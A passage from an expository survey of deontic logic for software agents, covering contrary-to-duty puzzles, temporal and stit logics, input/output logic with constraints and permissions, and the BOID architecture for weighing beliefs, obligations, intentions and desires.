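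Carmo and Jones kept revising their axioms, and Kjos-Hanssen's *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* derives a weak form of deontic explosion from the 2022 version. For example, if passing a course with a C is somewhat desirable and an A is no longer available, getting a C becomes obligatory. An agent that has missed its best option could therefore be obliged to do something mediocre.

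### Duties that change as options close

Temporal logics give each duty two times, the time when it is in force and the time of the act it requires. In the encyclopedia's example, you promise a friend on Monday that you will help her on Friday, and you always see her on Saturdays. On Monday you ought to help her on Friday, so you ought not to apologise on Saturday, since there should be nothing to apologise for. If you fail to turn up on Friday, then from that point you ought to apologise on Saturday. The two duties about apologising are never in force at the same time. There is no pragmatic oddity either, because by the time you ought to apologise, you can no longer keep the promise and have no duty to do so.

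At any moment, the relevant worlds are those still open, meaning those that share the actual world's history up to then. A conditional duty becomes unconditional once its condition is settled, that is, true in all the open worlds. It is not enough that the condition will turn out to be true. If you are going to break your promise on Friday, you do not yet have a duty to apologise on Monday, because you can still keep the promise then. This answers van Eck's dilemma by allowing detachment, but only once the condition is settled.

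In the borrowed car example, a temporal reasoner gives the right advice throughout. At eleven o'clock you ought to return the car and not phone, and after noon you ought to phone. But the program must track how long its rules last. The encyclopedia's derivation of the duty to apologise assumes that the rule about apologies is still in force on Friday, which does not follow from its being in force on Monday. The original duty also lapses when it becomes impossible to fulfil, so the program must store a record of it to identify what the apology is for.

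Chisholm's own example fits less well. Van der Torre and Tan point out that temporal solutions usually assume that the condition comes before the duty it triggers. But Jones would normally set out only after calling his neighbours to say he is coming. While he is deciding whether to call, he can still go, so under the temporal logic he ought to call. If he then stays at home, as he does in the example, his neighbours are expecting someone who never arrives. We ranked this world last, and he reached it by fulfilling his duty to call, the only duty he fulfilled. He also ought to have gone, but that is of no use to an agent that can predict its own failure.

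Some violations involve no sequence of events. The standard case is Prakken and Sergot's dog and warning sign: there must be no dog, if there is a dog there must be a sign, and, as an added rule, if there is no dog there must be no sign. If there is a dog, all the worlds still open contain it, because they share the present, so there cannot also be a duty in force now that there be no dog now. According to the encyclopedia, the rules and the fact are inconsistent in many temporal systems, and adding dates does not help because all the dates are the same. Software often has to monitor conditions of this kind. For example, if customer records must be encrypted and any unencrypted records must carry a flag, a record that is unencrypted now violates a duty that is still in force.

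### Duties to act

The logics discussed so far apply obligation to states of affairs. In 1988, John-Jules Meyer applied it to actions instead, using dynamic logic, which computer scientists had developed for reasoning about what is true after a program runs. In Meyer's system, an act is forbidden if performing it always leads to a state of violation, and obligatory if omitting it is forbidden. The system can express without contradiction that you ought to keep your promise, that after keeping it you ought not to apologise, and that after failing to keep it you ought to apologise. These statements resemble instructions that a program could follow.

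Dynamic deontic logics such as Meyer's give poor guidance after a violation. In Meyer's system, any sequence that begins with a forbidden act is itself forbidden, so it ends in violation. Once you have done something forbidden, every further act is therefore forbidden, and so is every omission. If you break a promise, for example, you are then forbidden both to apologise and not to apologise. Anglberger observed in 2008 that adding a principle to rule out such conflicts implies that no possible action is forbidden.

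Stit logic takes its name from "sees to it that" and represents agency through choices. It models time as a tree with one past and many possible futures. A history is a single complete path through the tree. At each moment, an agent's choices divide the histories passing through that moment into separate groups, one for each choice. The agent's choice confines the future to one group, but the agent has no control over which history in that group comes about. The agent sees to it that p if p holds in every history in the chosen group.

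John Horty combined this picture with obligation. He assigned each history a number for its value, and it ought to be that p if p holds in the best histories still open. On the obvious extension to agents, an agent ought to see to it that p if it ought to be that the agent sees to it that p. According to a review of Horty's 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this extension resolves some traditional puzzles but fails on an example about gambling.

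Suppose you have $5 and can either keep it or stake it on a bet that will leave you with $10 or nothing. Keeping the money allows one history, with a value of 5, and gambling allows two, with values of 10 and 0. In the best history you gamble and win, so it ought to be that you gamble. But few people would conclude that you ought to gamble, since you cannot choose to win and may be left with nothing.

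In *Agency and obligation* (1996), Horty therefore defined what an agent ought to do by comparing its choices using dominance, a concept from decision theory. *Session 10* (2019), lecture notes from Ruhr University Bochum, gives the details. One choice weakly dominates another if, whatever the other agents do, each of its possible outcomes is at least as good as each outcome of the other choice. It strongly dominates the other if it weakly dominates it and is not weakly dominated by it. A choice is optimal if no alternative strongly dominates it, and the agent ought to see to it that p if every optimal choice guarantees p. In the gambling case neither choice dominates, so both are optimal and the agent has no duty either way.

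Comparing choices case by case is only reliable if the cases do not depend on the choice. The notes give the example of a student who values slacking above studying whether she passes (6 against 4) or fails (2 against 0). By dominance, she should slack. But if studying raises her chance of passing from 10 to 80 per cent, it has an expected value of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2, against 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4 for slacking. Horty's definition avoids this mistake because its cases are based on other agents' choices, which the logic assumes are independent of the agent's own.

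The same definition applies to groups, and this matters for multi-agent systems because a group can fail to meet its obligation even when every member meets their own. In one example, two hosts can each invite guest A, invite guest B or do nothing. The party is worth 10 if they invite different guests, 2 if they invite the same guest, 1 if only one of them invites anybody, and 0 if neither does. Doing nothing is dominated for each host, so each ought to invite somebody. As a group, they ought to make sure that both guests are invited. If both hosts invite A, they meet their individual obligations but not their obligation as a group.

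In stit logic, what an agent ought to do after a violation depends on the histories still open. In Horty's example, Anne ought to fly to see her aunt, and if she doesn't, she ought to call. The best history at the start is one in which she flies. Once she has failed to fly, the best remaining history is one in which she calls. The values of the histories stay the same, and only the set of open histories shrinks. This is the temporal solution again, with the same difficulty over the dog and the sign. Stit logic also needs an agent for every duty to act. The encyclopedia mentions a car whose doors ought to be closed and whose warning light ought to come on if they are not. One could call the car an agent, but that may stretch the term.

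### Acting on what the agent knows

Dominance compares the results of actions, but an agent may not know which result it will get. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019) discusses several of Horty's puzzles about this uncertainty. In one, an agent bets on a coin it cannot see. It knows that it ought to win, whichever way the coin lies, but it cannot work out from this which side to bet on. In another, refraining wins the agent as much as a correct bet would. The agent should obviously refrain, but under the basic theory it does not know that it ought to, because if its bet would be right, refraining is no better than betting.

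Later logics use probability. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) represents an agent's beliefs as probabilities attached to histories, and defines what the agent ought to do based on those beliefs. In the Deontic Action Model Logic of *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026), each possible world has a number for its desirability. The agent simulates each available action, works out which worlds it would then consider possible, and averages their values to get the action's expected deontic value. An agent ought to perform an action under a condition if the condition holds after the action and no alternative has a higher expected value.

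Cignarale's main test is a well-known puzzle about ten miners who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. The rescuers do not know which, and they have only enough sandbags to block one shaft from an approaching flood. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, and blocking the wrong one kills them all. If they block neither, the water divides and one miner drowns. In the best worlds the rescuers block the right shaft, so a logic that considers only those worlds implies that they ought to block one of the two. But they ought to block neither, because that saves an expected nine miners, while blocking either shaft saves an expected (10 + 0)/2 = 5.

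The logic can also derive one agent's duty from what another agent would do with more information. Alice has to treat a patient who, unknown to her, is allergic to the usual drug. That drug almost always works, but never in patients with the allergy, and an alternative works 40 per cent of the time in everyone. As far as Alice knows, the usual drug is worth (100 + 0)/2 = 50 and the alternative 40, so she ought to give the usual one. If she knew about the allergy, the values would be 0 and 40, and she ought to give the alternative. Her colleague Bethany does know, so the logic yields a duty for Bethany to tell her.

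The averages treat all the worlds an agent considers possible as equally likely, which Cignarale plans to change. Ties are also a problem. In Horty's gambling example with even odds, keeping the $5 and gambling both have an expected value of 5, so the definition makes both obligatory, although you cannot do both. Cignarale accepts that several obligations may hold at once and leaves resolving conflicts between them to other work. The logic does not yet have a permission operator to express the sensible conclusion that you may do either.

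An agent that has made a mistake can go on using this method, because at the next decision it compares the actions still available. But the comparison includes no record that the agent has violated anything. The agent will apologise for a broken promise only if somebody has given higher values to the worlds where it apologises. In the examples, the values come from counting lives or from success rates. A tenancy agreement that forbids dogs contains no such numbers, so the designer of a letting agent's software would have to invent them before the logic could derive any duty.

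## Input/output logic: norms as rules without truth values, from 2000

A tenancy agreement contains rules but no numbers for how good each outcome is. Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, derives duties from such rules without ranking worlds. It grew out of an old philosophical puzzle about whether norms can take part in logical inference at all.

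### Jørgensen's dilemma

The inference "Keep your promises; this is one of your promises; therefore, keep this promise" looks valid. But a valid inference never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and "keep your promises" is neither true nor false. Karpov (2013), in *Why there was no success in resolving Jörgensen’s Dilemma*, quotes the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen's statement of the puzzle: by the accepted definition, only sentences that can be true or false can serve as premises, yet it seems evident that one imperative can follow from another. According to Sievers (2016), Jørgensen raised the problem in 1937 and Alf Ross named it after him in 1944, but neither solved it.

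A norm is different from a statement that the norm is in force. When a landlord writes "no dogs" into a lease, you can obey the rule, break it or criticise it as unfair, but it makes no sense to call it false. If a neighbour tells you that the lease forbids dogs, that statement is true if the lease contains the clause and false otherwise.

Makinson and van der Torre (2003), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, complain that philosophers widely accept this distinction while deontic logicians work as if they had never heard of it. The usual systems negate norms and join them with "and" and "or" like ordinary propositions. Possible-worlds semantics, which spread from the 1960s, also gives each norm a truth value.

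### A code as a set of pairs

In input/output logic, a norm is an ordered pair (a, x), meaning that if a is the case, x ought to be. Both a and x are ordinary propositions, but the pair is not a formula, so it cannot be negated or placed inside a larger formula. A code G is a set of such pairs. An unconditional norm has the form (⊤, x), where ⊤ is a logical truth, so its condition always holds. Makinson and van der Torre describe logic as only the code's "secretarial assistant", which prepares the facts before they go into the code and unpacks the requirements that come out.

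The inference about promises then becomes a claim about a code, G. If G contains the pair (this is your promise, you keep it), then the input "this is your promise" yields the output "you keep it". The claim that G yields this output is true or false even if the norm itself is neither.

The simplest way to compute the output is

out1(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))).

Here A is the set of facts, Cn(A) is everything that follows from A in classical logic, and G(B) is the set of all x for which G contains a pair (a, x) with a in B. Suppose a driverless taxi has the norm "if it is snowing, drive slowly", and its sensors report that it is dark and snowing. The inner Cn derives "it is snowing" from the report, and the norm then gives "the taxi drives slowly". The outer Cn adds whatever follows from that, such as "the taxi drives slowly or stops".

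Three rules describe how out1 behaves. Strengthening the input extends a norm from a general condition to a more specific one, such as from snow to snow in the dark. The other two are SDL's aggregation and inheritance principles under new names, so Ross's puzzle about mailing or burning the letter remains. The odd result that logical truths are obligatory also remains, because Cn always includes them.

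Facts do not automatically become requirements. If it is snowing, the taxi cannot conclude that it ought to be snowing. This is an advantage over the preference semantics of the dyadic logics, in which Jones, given that he stays at home, ought to stay at home. The taxi also cannot reason backwards from the fact that it is driving fast to the conclusion that it ought not to be snowing. Blocking both inferences depends on keeping facts out of the output. Makinson and van der Torre show that if the strongest of their operations also includes every fact in its output, it collapses into classical logic, with each norm (a, x) reduced to the material conditional a → x.

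### Reasoning by cases and reusing outputs

Simple-minded output, as its inventors call out1, misses some conclusions that a person would draw. Hansen and van der Torre (2008), in *Deontic Logic in Computer Science*, bring this out with three abstract norms, which can be given to the taxi as follows. If it is snowing, drive slowly. If it is raining, drive slowly. If you drive slowly, switch on the warning lights. The output depends on the operation:

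| Facts | out1 | out2 | out3 | out4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is snowing | slow | slow | slow, lights | slow, lights |
| It is snowing or raining | nothing | slow | nothing | slow, lights |

"Nothing" means nothing beyond logical truths. In the second row, the sensor cannot distinguish snow from rain. Neither norm's condition follows from "snow or rain", so out1 yields no duty to slow down, although the taxi ought to slow down in either case.

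Basic output, out2, adds reasoning by cases. It computes Cn(G(V)) for every complete set of propositions V that contains the facts, and keeps what all the results have in common. A complete set is consistent and contains, for every proposition, either that proposition or its negation. (For technical reasons, the set of all formulas also counts as complete.) Every V that contains "snow or rain" contains "snow" or contains "rain", so "slow" is in every result.

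Reusable output, out3, lets requirements serve as conditions for further norms. It considers every set B that contains the facts, everything that follows from B, and whatever the norms require given B. Its output is what all the sets Cn(G(B)) have in common. Once the code requires the taxi to drive slowly, "slow" is in every such B, so the norm about lights applies. The operation out4 considers only the complete sets of out2 that contain whatever the norms require given them, so it does what both out2 and out3 do.

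The operations out3 and out4 apply norms both to facts and to other norms' outputs, so they allow factual and deontic detachment together. This combination produced the contradiction in Chisholm's story.

### The cottage with a dog

A simpler example, which Makinson and van der Torre adapt from Prakken and Sergot, already defeats out1. A holiday cottage must have neither a fence nor a dog. But if someone does keep a dog there, the cottage needs a fence as well as a warning sign. With f for "fence", d for "dog" and w for "warning sign", the code contains two pairs:

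- (⊤, ¬(f ∨ d))
- (d, f ∧ w)

The tenant has a dog, so the only fact is d. The second norm gives f and w. The first gives ¬f by inheritance, and strengthening the input extends that prohibition to the case where there is a dog. The output therefore contains both f (a fence) and ¬f (no fence), and since the outer Cn adds every classical consequence, it contains every other formula as well.

Li, Yu and van der Torre observe in *Rational Monotony in Input/Output Logic* that all four operations have this problem because they allow strengthening of the input. Without that rule, a norm about dogs would no longer apply when the recorded fact is that the cottage has a large dog, because the condition and the fact would not match exactly. Makinson and van der Torre consider dropping the rule too heavy-handed.

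Input/output logic can make its output consistent with the facts by removing just enough norms. For a set of norms G and a set of facts A, the maxfamily contains every maximal subset G′ of G for which out(G′, A) is consistent with A. "Maximal" means that restoring any removed norm would make the output inconsistent with A. The outfamily contains the outputs of these subsets.

In the cottage example, the whole code fails the test because its output is contradictory. The first norm alone also fails, because it requires ¬d and there is a dog. The second norm alone passes, with an output of f ∧ w. The maxfamily therefore has one member, and the tenant ought to put up a fence and a sign.

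### Jones again

In *Constrained I/O logics*, Parent and van der Torre (2015) run the Chisholm set through out3 in the same way. With h for helping and t for telling, the norms are (⊤, h), (h, t) and (¬h, ¬t), and the fact is ¬h.

Without the constraint, the first norm yields h, out3 reuses h to obtain t, and the third norm yields ¬t. The constraint removes the first norm, because h contradicts the fact ¬h, and keeps the other two. Nothing now triggers (h, t), so the only requirement is ¬t, and Jones ought not to tell his neighbours that he is coming. If the input is h instead, all three norms remain and he ought to help and tell.

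The sentences are consistent and, written as separate pairs, none makes another redundant. Since h is no longer in the output, Jones does not have the absurd duty to go and help unannounced. The method also handles an agent that repeatedly fails in its duties. Suppose you ought to keep a promise, to apologise if you do not keep it, and to be ashamed if you do neither. If the input is a broken promise, the output is the apology, which changes to shame if the input also includes the failure to apologise.

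Because h disappears, the output does not show that Jones has violated anything, so a program must compare his conduct with what the code required before ¬h was entered. The program must also decide when to enter ¬h. Parent and van der Torre read the input as something that has happened and cannot be changed. If Jones has only decided to stay at home, entering ¬h would excuse him too early, just as Carmo and Jones's actual obligations did.

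The constraint handles Forrester's gentle murder less well. If k stands for "Smith kills Jones" and g for "he does it gently", the norms are (⊤, ¬k) and (k, k ∧ g). Given k, the constraint removes the contradiction by dropping the prohibition, which leaves k ∧ g. But k follows from k ∧ g, so the output still includes a requirement that Smith kill Jones.

### What the constraint cuts away

Makinson and van der Torre list several doubts about their own method. The most troubling for a programmer is that the result depends on how the norms are worded. The cottage code has "no fence or dog" as one norm, but a landlord might write "no fence" and "no dog" as separate clauses. When there is a dog, "no dog" must be dropped. "No fence" can be kept, but not together with the norm requiring a fence and a sign. The maxfamily then has two members. One yields "no fence" and the other "a fence and a sign",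 so the tenant no longer has a clear instruction.

The method can also remove too much. Suppose the code contains only the combined norm against fences and dogs. Once there is a dog, the constraint removes that norm entirely, and nothing forbids the tenant from building a fence too. Most people would say the prohibition on fences still holds.

Splitting every compound requirement into its parts beforehand would restore it, but would also bring back the two rival answers in the original example, where the combined norm gave the right result. The inventors say this repair "looks suspiciously like hacking". The dependence on wording seems to me a real defect, because a lawyer would not normally expect a tenant's duties to change when an editor divides a clause in two.

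It is also unclear when to apply the constraint. If the second norm required only a sign, the unconstrained output would be "no fence, no dog and a sign". This is consistent in itself but contradicts the fact that there is a dog. The full output is useful advice if the tenant can still send the dog away. Otherwise, the duty to have no dog is no help, but removing the combined norm also removes the ban on fences.

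### Leaving the code whole

Another way to prevent the explosion is to give up inheritance, which input/output logicians call weakening of the output. *"Sing and Dance!" Input/Output Logics without Weakening*, by Parent and van der Torre, builds on work by Audun Stolpe and develops operations that output the required propositions and their conjunctions, but not everything these imply. In the cottage example, the output then contains "no fence or dog", "a fence and a sign", and their contradictory conjunction, but arbitrary duties no longer follow.

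The program can sort this output by comparing it with the facts. Requirements that the facts contradict are violations, and the rest are what Parent and van der Torre call cues for action. "No fence or dog" is a violation because there is a dog, while "a fence and a sign" is a cue. Sorting the output this way preserves the record of violations, which the constrained method loses. But if the landlord splits the first clause, "no fence" also becomes a cue, and the tenant again has conflicting advice.

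Without weakening, an agent required to do two things cannot infer a separate duty to do each. This is sometimes the right result. In an example by Lou Goble, the guests at a party in Gene's honour ought to sing and dance, because Gene loves the combination and cannot bear one without the other. Fred only dances, and Gene's tantrum ruins the party, so it would be odd to say Fred fulfilled a duty to dance. But when an agent must lock the door and switch off the lights, doing one is usually better than doing neither, so a programmer would have to write the two duties separately.

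Parent and van der Torre also change how outputs feed into further norms. If you ought to exercise hard every day, and ought to eat heartily if you do, out3 derives that you ought to eat heartily, which is poor advice for someone who doesn't exercise. Their version yields only a combined duty to exercise and eat heartily, without a separate duty to eat heartily.

It has two faults of its own, which they acknowledge. It brings back the pragmatic oddity, so someone with a forbidden dog has a duty both to have no dog and to put up a sign warning of it. They do not think such combinations are always wrong, since someone who fails to pay a tax usually has to pay both the tax and a fine. The second fault, which is harder to excuse, is that a violation can trigger unrelated norms. The fact that there is a dog contradicts the requirement that there be none, and a contradiction implies everything.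 If the code says to call a builder when the roof leaks, a tenant with a dog and a sound roof therefore has a duty to have no dog and to call a builder. Possible remedies include a consistency check at this step and a base logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything.

### Cautious and bold obligations

When the maxfamily has several members, the agent must derive a list of duties from several outputs. A proposition is a cautious obligation if it is in every member of the outfamily, and a bold obligation if it is in at least one. Logicians also call these two approaches sceptical and credulous reasoning, respectively. For conflicts that involve no violation, requiring each output to be internally consistent is enough.

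In the earlier example, a person has promised one friend to meet Jones and another not to. The person also ought to visit Tom and, if visiting him, to hand him a letter. Each maximal subset drops one of the two promises. Under the bold approach, there is a duty to meet Jones and a duty not to, but no duty to do both, because no single output contains both. Under the cautious approach, there is no duty either way about Jones. In both cases, out3 still yields the duty to hand over the letter, an inference that several weakenings of SDL could not preserve.

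The shopping agent with three debts and money for only one shows the practical difference. If its spending limit acts as a further constraint, each maximal subset contains one of the debts. The bold obligations are to pay Amazon, to pay eBay and to pay the broker. The only cautious obligation concerning these debts is to pay at least one of the three. A bold agent therefore knows about every debt but still has to choose which to pay, while a cautious agent may overlook how much it owes.

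The cautious approach can leave almost no obligations. Suppose that if Alice comes to dinner, Bob ought to come; if Bob comes, Carol ought to come; and if Carol comes, Alice ought not to. This has the same structure as an example that Makinson and van der Torre call the Möbius strip. If Alice is coming, the three norms conflict, but dropping any one of them restores consistency. Without the first norm, neither Bob nor Carol is required to come; without the second, only Bob is; and without the third, both are. Since neither guest is required in every case, there is no cautious obligation for either to come.

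Priorities between norms can narrow the choice. In the version that Parent and van der Torre favour, one subset is at least as good as another if, for each norm found only in the second, the first has a norm of its own that is at least as strong. They apply this to a medical case with three norms, from strongest to weakest:

1. A patient who has chemotherapy ought to have a high white blood cell count.
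2. Given certain test results, the patient ought to have chemotherapy.
3. Given the same results, the patient ought not to have chemotherapy.

If the test results are the only input, the second norm takes priority over the third and the patient ought to have chemotherapy. But if the blood count is already low, chemotherapy would lead to a violation of the strongest norm. The preferred subset then contains the first and third norms, and the output is to hold off on treatment, which is what doctors usually do.

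Comparing whole sets of norms can give a different answer from applying rules one at a time. In John Horty's order puzzle, a priest tells you to turn the heating on, a bishop tells you to open the window, and a cardinal, who outranks both, tells you not to open the window if the heating is on. The procedure that Broersen and colleagues use for defeasible rules starts with the bishop's order, because the cardinal's does not yet apply. It then adds the priest's, so the heating is on and the window is open, in breach of the cardinal's order. The preferred subset leaves out the priest's order, so you ought to open the window and have no duty to turn on the heating.

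The two methods are still closely linked. If facts also count as outputs, the extensions of Raymond Reiter's default logic, a standard logic of defeasible rules, are exactly the largest members of the outfamily under out3.

### Three kinds of permission

Given input a, x is weakly permitted if ¬x is not in the output. The permission may no longer hold under a more specific condition. For example, you may be free to park in a street in general but not on market day.

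For strong permission, the code needs a second set P of explicit permissions, written as pairs like the obligations. Hansen and van der Torre describe two kinds of strong permission, the first of which, static permission, specifies what citizens may do. To test whether x is statically permitted, one takes a single permission from P, treats it temporarily as an obligation, and checks whether it and G together yield x. Only one permission is used at a time because two actions can each be permitted without being permitted together, as when Alice may drink and may drive but may not do both.

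Dynamic permission covers actions that legislators cannot forbid. An action is dynamically permitted if a new prohibition on it would, in circumstances that could arise, also forbid something the code already permits in the static sense.

Hansen and van der Torre's example has a child who must do homework and who may watch television if the homework is done. Nothing in the code mentions the radio. With out1, the three kinds come apart:

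| Activity | Weak | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television, given that the homework is done | yes | yes | yes |
| Television, with nothing known about the homework | yes | no | yes |
| Radio | yes | no | no |

In the middle row, the child cannot cite the permission, because its condition may not hold. But the parents cannot consistently ban television outright, since the ban would cover evenings when the homework is done. They can ban the radio at any time. Under out3, the child could claim the television permission before doing any homework, because the code requires homework and out3 reuses that requirement as an input, as if the homework were done. An access-control program should probably not treat a requirement as already met.

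Static permission fails when a permission should override a prohibition. If parking is forbidden but residents may park, adding the residents' permission to the obligations produces a contradiction, and residents may then do anything. Stolpe, in *A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation*, avoids this by giving explicit permissions priority and cutting back the obligations that conflict with them. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, in *Permissive and Regulative Norms in Deontic Logic*, define an obligation with exceptions as one that follows from the code and conflicts with no strong permission.

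Olszewski and colleagues also extend weak and static permission to sixteen input/output logics, half of which have a consistency check in their rules. They illustrate the check with a citizen of both Luxembourg and Poland. Luxembourg obliges its citizens to vote in European elections, Poland only permits it, and nobody may vote twice. Without the check, the obligation and the permission combine into voting in both countries. The check blocks this because the facts rule out casting both votes. Weakening causes problems here too. If one medicine is safe only in combination with another, permission to take both should not imply permission to take the first alone. *Obligations and permissions, algebraically* (2024) generalises weak permission further, to codes whose underlying logic is not classical.

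### The case for keeping possible worlds

A defender of possible worlds can answer Jørgensen by reading O p as the neighbour's statement rather than the landlord's rule. O p then means that some code requires p, which is true or false, and the ideal worlds are those in which everyone complies with the code. This reply works well for truth values, but the cottage code has the same ideal worlds with or without its second norm, because none of them contains a fence or a dog. Representing what the second norm adds requires a ranking of the non-ideal worlds, which somebody has to construct from the rules.

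Modal logic is also more flexible than its critics' philosophical complaint suggests. Parent and van der Torre concede that much of its popularity comes from letting logicians choose the axioms they think right, and their work on weakening is partly an attempt to match that freedom. The two approaches are also closer than they look, since modal operators can characterise some input/output operations.

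The practical advantage of possible worlds is that they can explain why something is *not* obligatory. If a tenant without a dog asks why no sign is needed, a modal logician can describe a world in which everyone obeys every rule and there is no sign. Olszewski and colleagues acknowledge that input/output logic has no such counter-models. A program can compute the whole output in a finite form, as *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) does with a solver for propositional logic, and check that the output doesn't include the sign. That answer helps the tenant less than a description of a cottage that complies with the lease and has no sign.

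## BOID: obligations among beliefs, intentions and desires, from 2001

Input/output logic computes what a code requires of an agent. The agent also has beliefs about its situation, intentions (plans it has already made) and desires, any of which can conflict with its obligations. Broersen and colleagues designed the BOID architecture for an agent that cannot act on all of these. In their view, such an agent's main problem is to decide which desires and obligations to follow, given its beliefs and intentions. BOID adds obligations to the beliefs, desires and intentions of a BDI agent.

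### Components, priorities and feedback

Each component is a set of defeasible rules of the form "if a, then b". A rule's component determines whether it is read as a belief, an obligation, an intention or a desire. "If it rains, the streets are wet" is a belief, while "if you have borrowed a car, you return it on time" could be an obligation. Some rules have no condition and always apply. The intentions are decisions from earlier rounds of deliberation. The agent's observations are separate from all four components, and no rule can override them.

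A priority function ranks the rules, and the program builds an extension as in the porch light example. It starts from the observations, takes the applicable rule with the highest priority, adds its conclusion and whatever now follows logically, and repeats this until no rule is applicable. A rule stops being applicable once its conclusion is in the set. The original definition lacked this condition and, read literally, would leave the program stuck on a top-priority rule it had already applied. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) includes the condition.

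One of the examples from 2001 concerns a person who ought to visit their mother-in-law this weekend but already plans to go to a conference. It takes four rules:

- Obligation: visit her.
- Intention: attend the conference.
- Belief: if you attend the conference, you do not visit her.
- Belief: if you visit her, you do not attend the conference.

Suppose beliefs have the highest priority, followed by intentions and then obligations. Neither belief applies at first, so the program adds "attend". This triggers the first belief, which adds "do not visit", so the obligation can no longer apply. If obligations instead come before intentions, the program adds "visit" and then "do not attend", and the person misses the conference.

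The agent applies its beliefs again after every step, so that it works out the consequences of one commitment before it takes on the next. Broersen and colleagues draw this as feedback loops from the other components to the beliefs. It only helps if the beliefs state that each option rules out the other, and the original wording of the example mentions only that going to the conference rules out the visit. Without the last rule, an agent that puts obligations first would add "visit", find no belief that rules out the conference, and add "attend" too. It could then no longer apply the belief that the two are incompatible, and would plan to do both.

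The finished extension goes to a planner, which looks for actions that would bring it about. The agent then updates its components, observes the world again and starts over.

### Fifteen conflicts and six orders

A conflict can arise within any one of the four components or among any combination of them, which makes 2⁴ − 1 = 15 types. Four are internal to one component, such as a conflict between the duties to be honest and to be polite. Six involve two components. For example, a belief conflicts with an intention if I plan to see my mother-in-law and then find that my car has broken down. Four involve three components. Suppose I intend to smoke, I know this is a non-smoking area, and I ought to smoke in a smoking area if I smoke at all. Any two of these are compatible, but all three together are not. The last type involves all four components.

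Broersen and colleagues resolve conflicts between the four components by ranking the components. They consider only the six of the 24 possible rankings that put beliefs first, which they call realistic. An agent that let intentions override beliefs would keep relying on the broken-down car.

The remaining order defines the type of agent. A social agent puts obligations before desires, and a selfish agent does the reverse. A stable agent, which they also call simple-minded, puts intentions before both, and an open-minded agent puts them last. Dastani and van der Torre imagine an agent that is obliged to settle a debt, intends to attend a conference and desires to go on holiday, but believes that it can afford only one of the three. The six orders lead to these choices:

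| Order | Type | First choice | If that falls through |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOD | social, stable | conference | debt |
| BIDO | selfish, stable | conference | holiday |
| BOID | social | debt | conference |
| BODI | social, open-minded | debt | holiday |
| BDIO | selfish | holiday | conference |
| BDOI | selfish, open-minded | holiday | debt |

In the story, one agent chooses the holiday and settles for the conference when the travel agencies have sold out, which fits BDIO. Another pays the debt on one occasion and chooses the conference on the next. This second agent matches no row of the table, because it gives obligations and intentions equal priority and ranks both above desires. The meaning of "stable" also changed between the two papers. In the 2002 paper, an agent is stable if its intentions override its desires, even if its obligations override its intentions, so the order BOID now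 counts as stable too.

Ranking whole components is crude, since in a social agent even the most trivial obligation overrides the strongest desire. Dastani and van der Torre accept that an agent may rank some obligations above some desires and others below, and they suggest dividing the components into smaller parts, each with its own place in the order. An agent divided this way may no longer be "social" or "selfish" as a whole.

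### Wishful thinking

The argument for putting beliefs before desires comes from the philosopher Richmond Thomason. Thomason (2010), in *Desires and Defaults*, a working version of a paper first published in 2000, describes someone who would like a long vacation but cannot get time off work. Broersen and colleagues turn this into three rules:

- Belief: there is no time off.
- Belief: if there is no time off, there is no vacation.
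- Desire: there is a vacation.

With beliefs first, the program adds "no time off" and then "no vacation", and the desire cannot apply. With desires first, it first adds "vacation". The first belief still applies and adds "no time off", but the second does not, because its conclusion contradicts "vacation". The agent ends up with a vacation and no time off, because it ignores the belief that makes the desire unrealistic.

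Thomason gives another example. I am away from home, I believe that my umbrella is at home, and I would like to have it with me in an hour. If desires could override beliefs, I might plan just to wait for an hour, since wanting the umbrella would be enough for me to conclude that I will have it.

*Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005) gives a test for realistic desires that does not depend on how a program calculates its extensions. Roughly, the test removes some of the desires that the agent has acted on and recalculates the extensions. The desires were realistic if some new extension uses only belief rules that the agent was already using. The desire for a vacation fails because, without it, the agent uses a belief rule it was not using before, the one from "no time off" to "no vacation".

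Giving beliefs priority does not prevent every kind of wishful thinking. In another of Thomason's examples, I would like a decaf coffee, and I can have one only if decaf is available. The corresponding rules are the desire "I have decaf" and the belief "if I have decaf, decaf is available". Nothing contradicts the desire, so it enters the extension and triggers the belief rule. Wanting decaf thus leads me to conclude that it is available. The example also passes the 2005 test, since removing the desire leaves no belief rule in use. Thomason concludes from it that a logic of beliefs and desires without planning is either inadequate or highly incomplete.

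The priority can also suppress a sensible desire. In an example from the 2005 paper, an agent believes that a fence is white and desires it to be green. If the rules do not mention time, the belief defeats the desire and the agent never paints the fence. Broersen and colleagues call this an apparent conflict, because the belief is about the present and the desire about the future. An obligation can fail the same way. If customer records must be encrypted and the agent observes that they are not, the observation defeats the obligation just when the agent should encrypt them. To prevent this, the programmer has to include a time in the rule, such as "encrypted by tonight".

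### Why the agent builds whole extensions

If several applicable rules share the highest priority, the program applies each of them separately and continues from each result. It may therefore produce several extensions, and the agent has to choose one.

Broersen and colleagues use an example from Dignum and colleagues to explain why a BOID agent should not choose earlier. Al is obliged to do one task for Bob and another for Chris, and cannot do both. Another norm requires him to tell Bob if he does not intend to do Bob's task. Many methods in artificial intelligence would isolate the smallest set of conflicting items, here the two tasks, and choose between them. But the norm about telling Bob may affect the choice, because Bob's task might be trivial while failing to tell him would make Al look unreliable. The duty to tell Bob arises only after Al has decided against the task, so he would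 miss it if he compared only his current duties.

If the two obligations have equal priority, BOID produces two extensions. In one, Al does Bob's task but not Chris's. In the other, he does Chris's task but not Bob's, and tells Bob so. Al can then compare the two courses of action, including their consequences.

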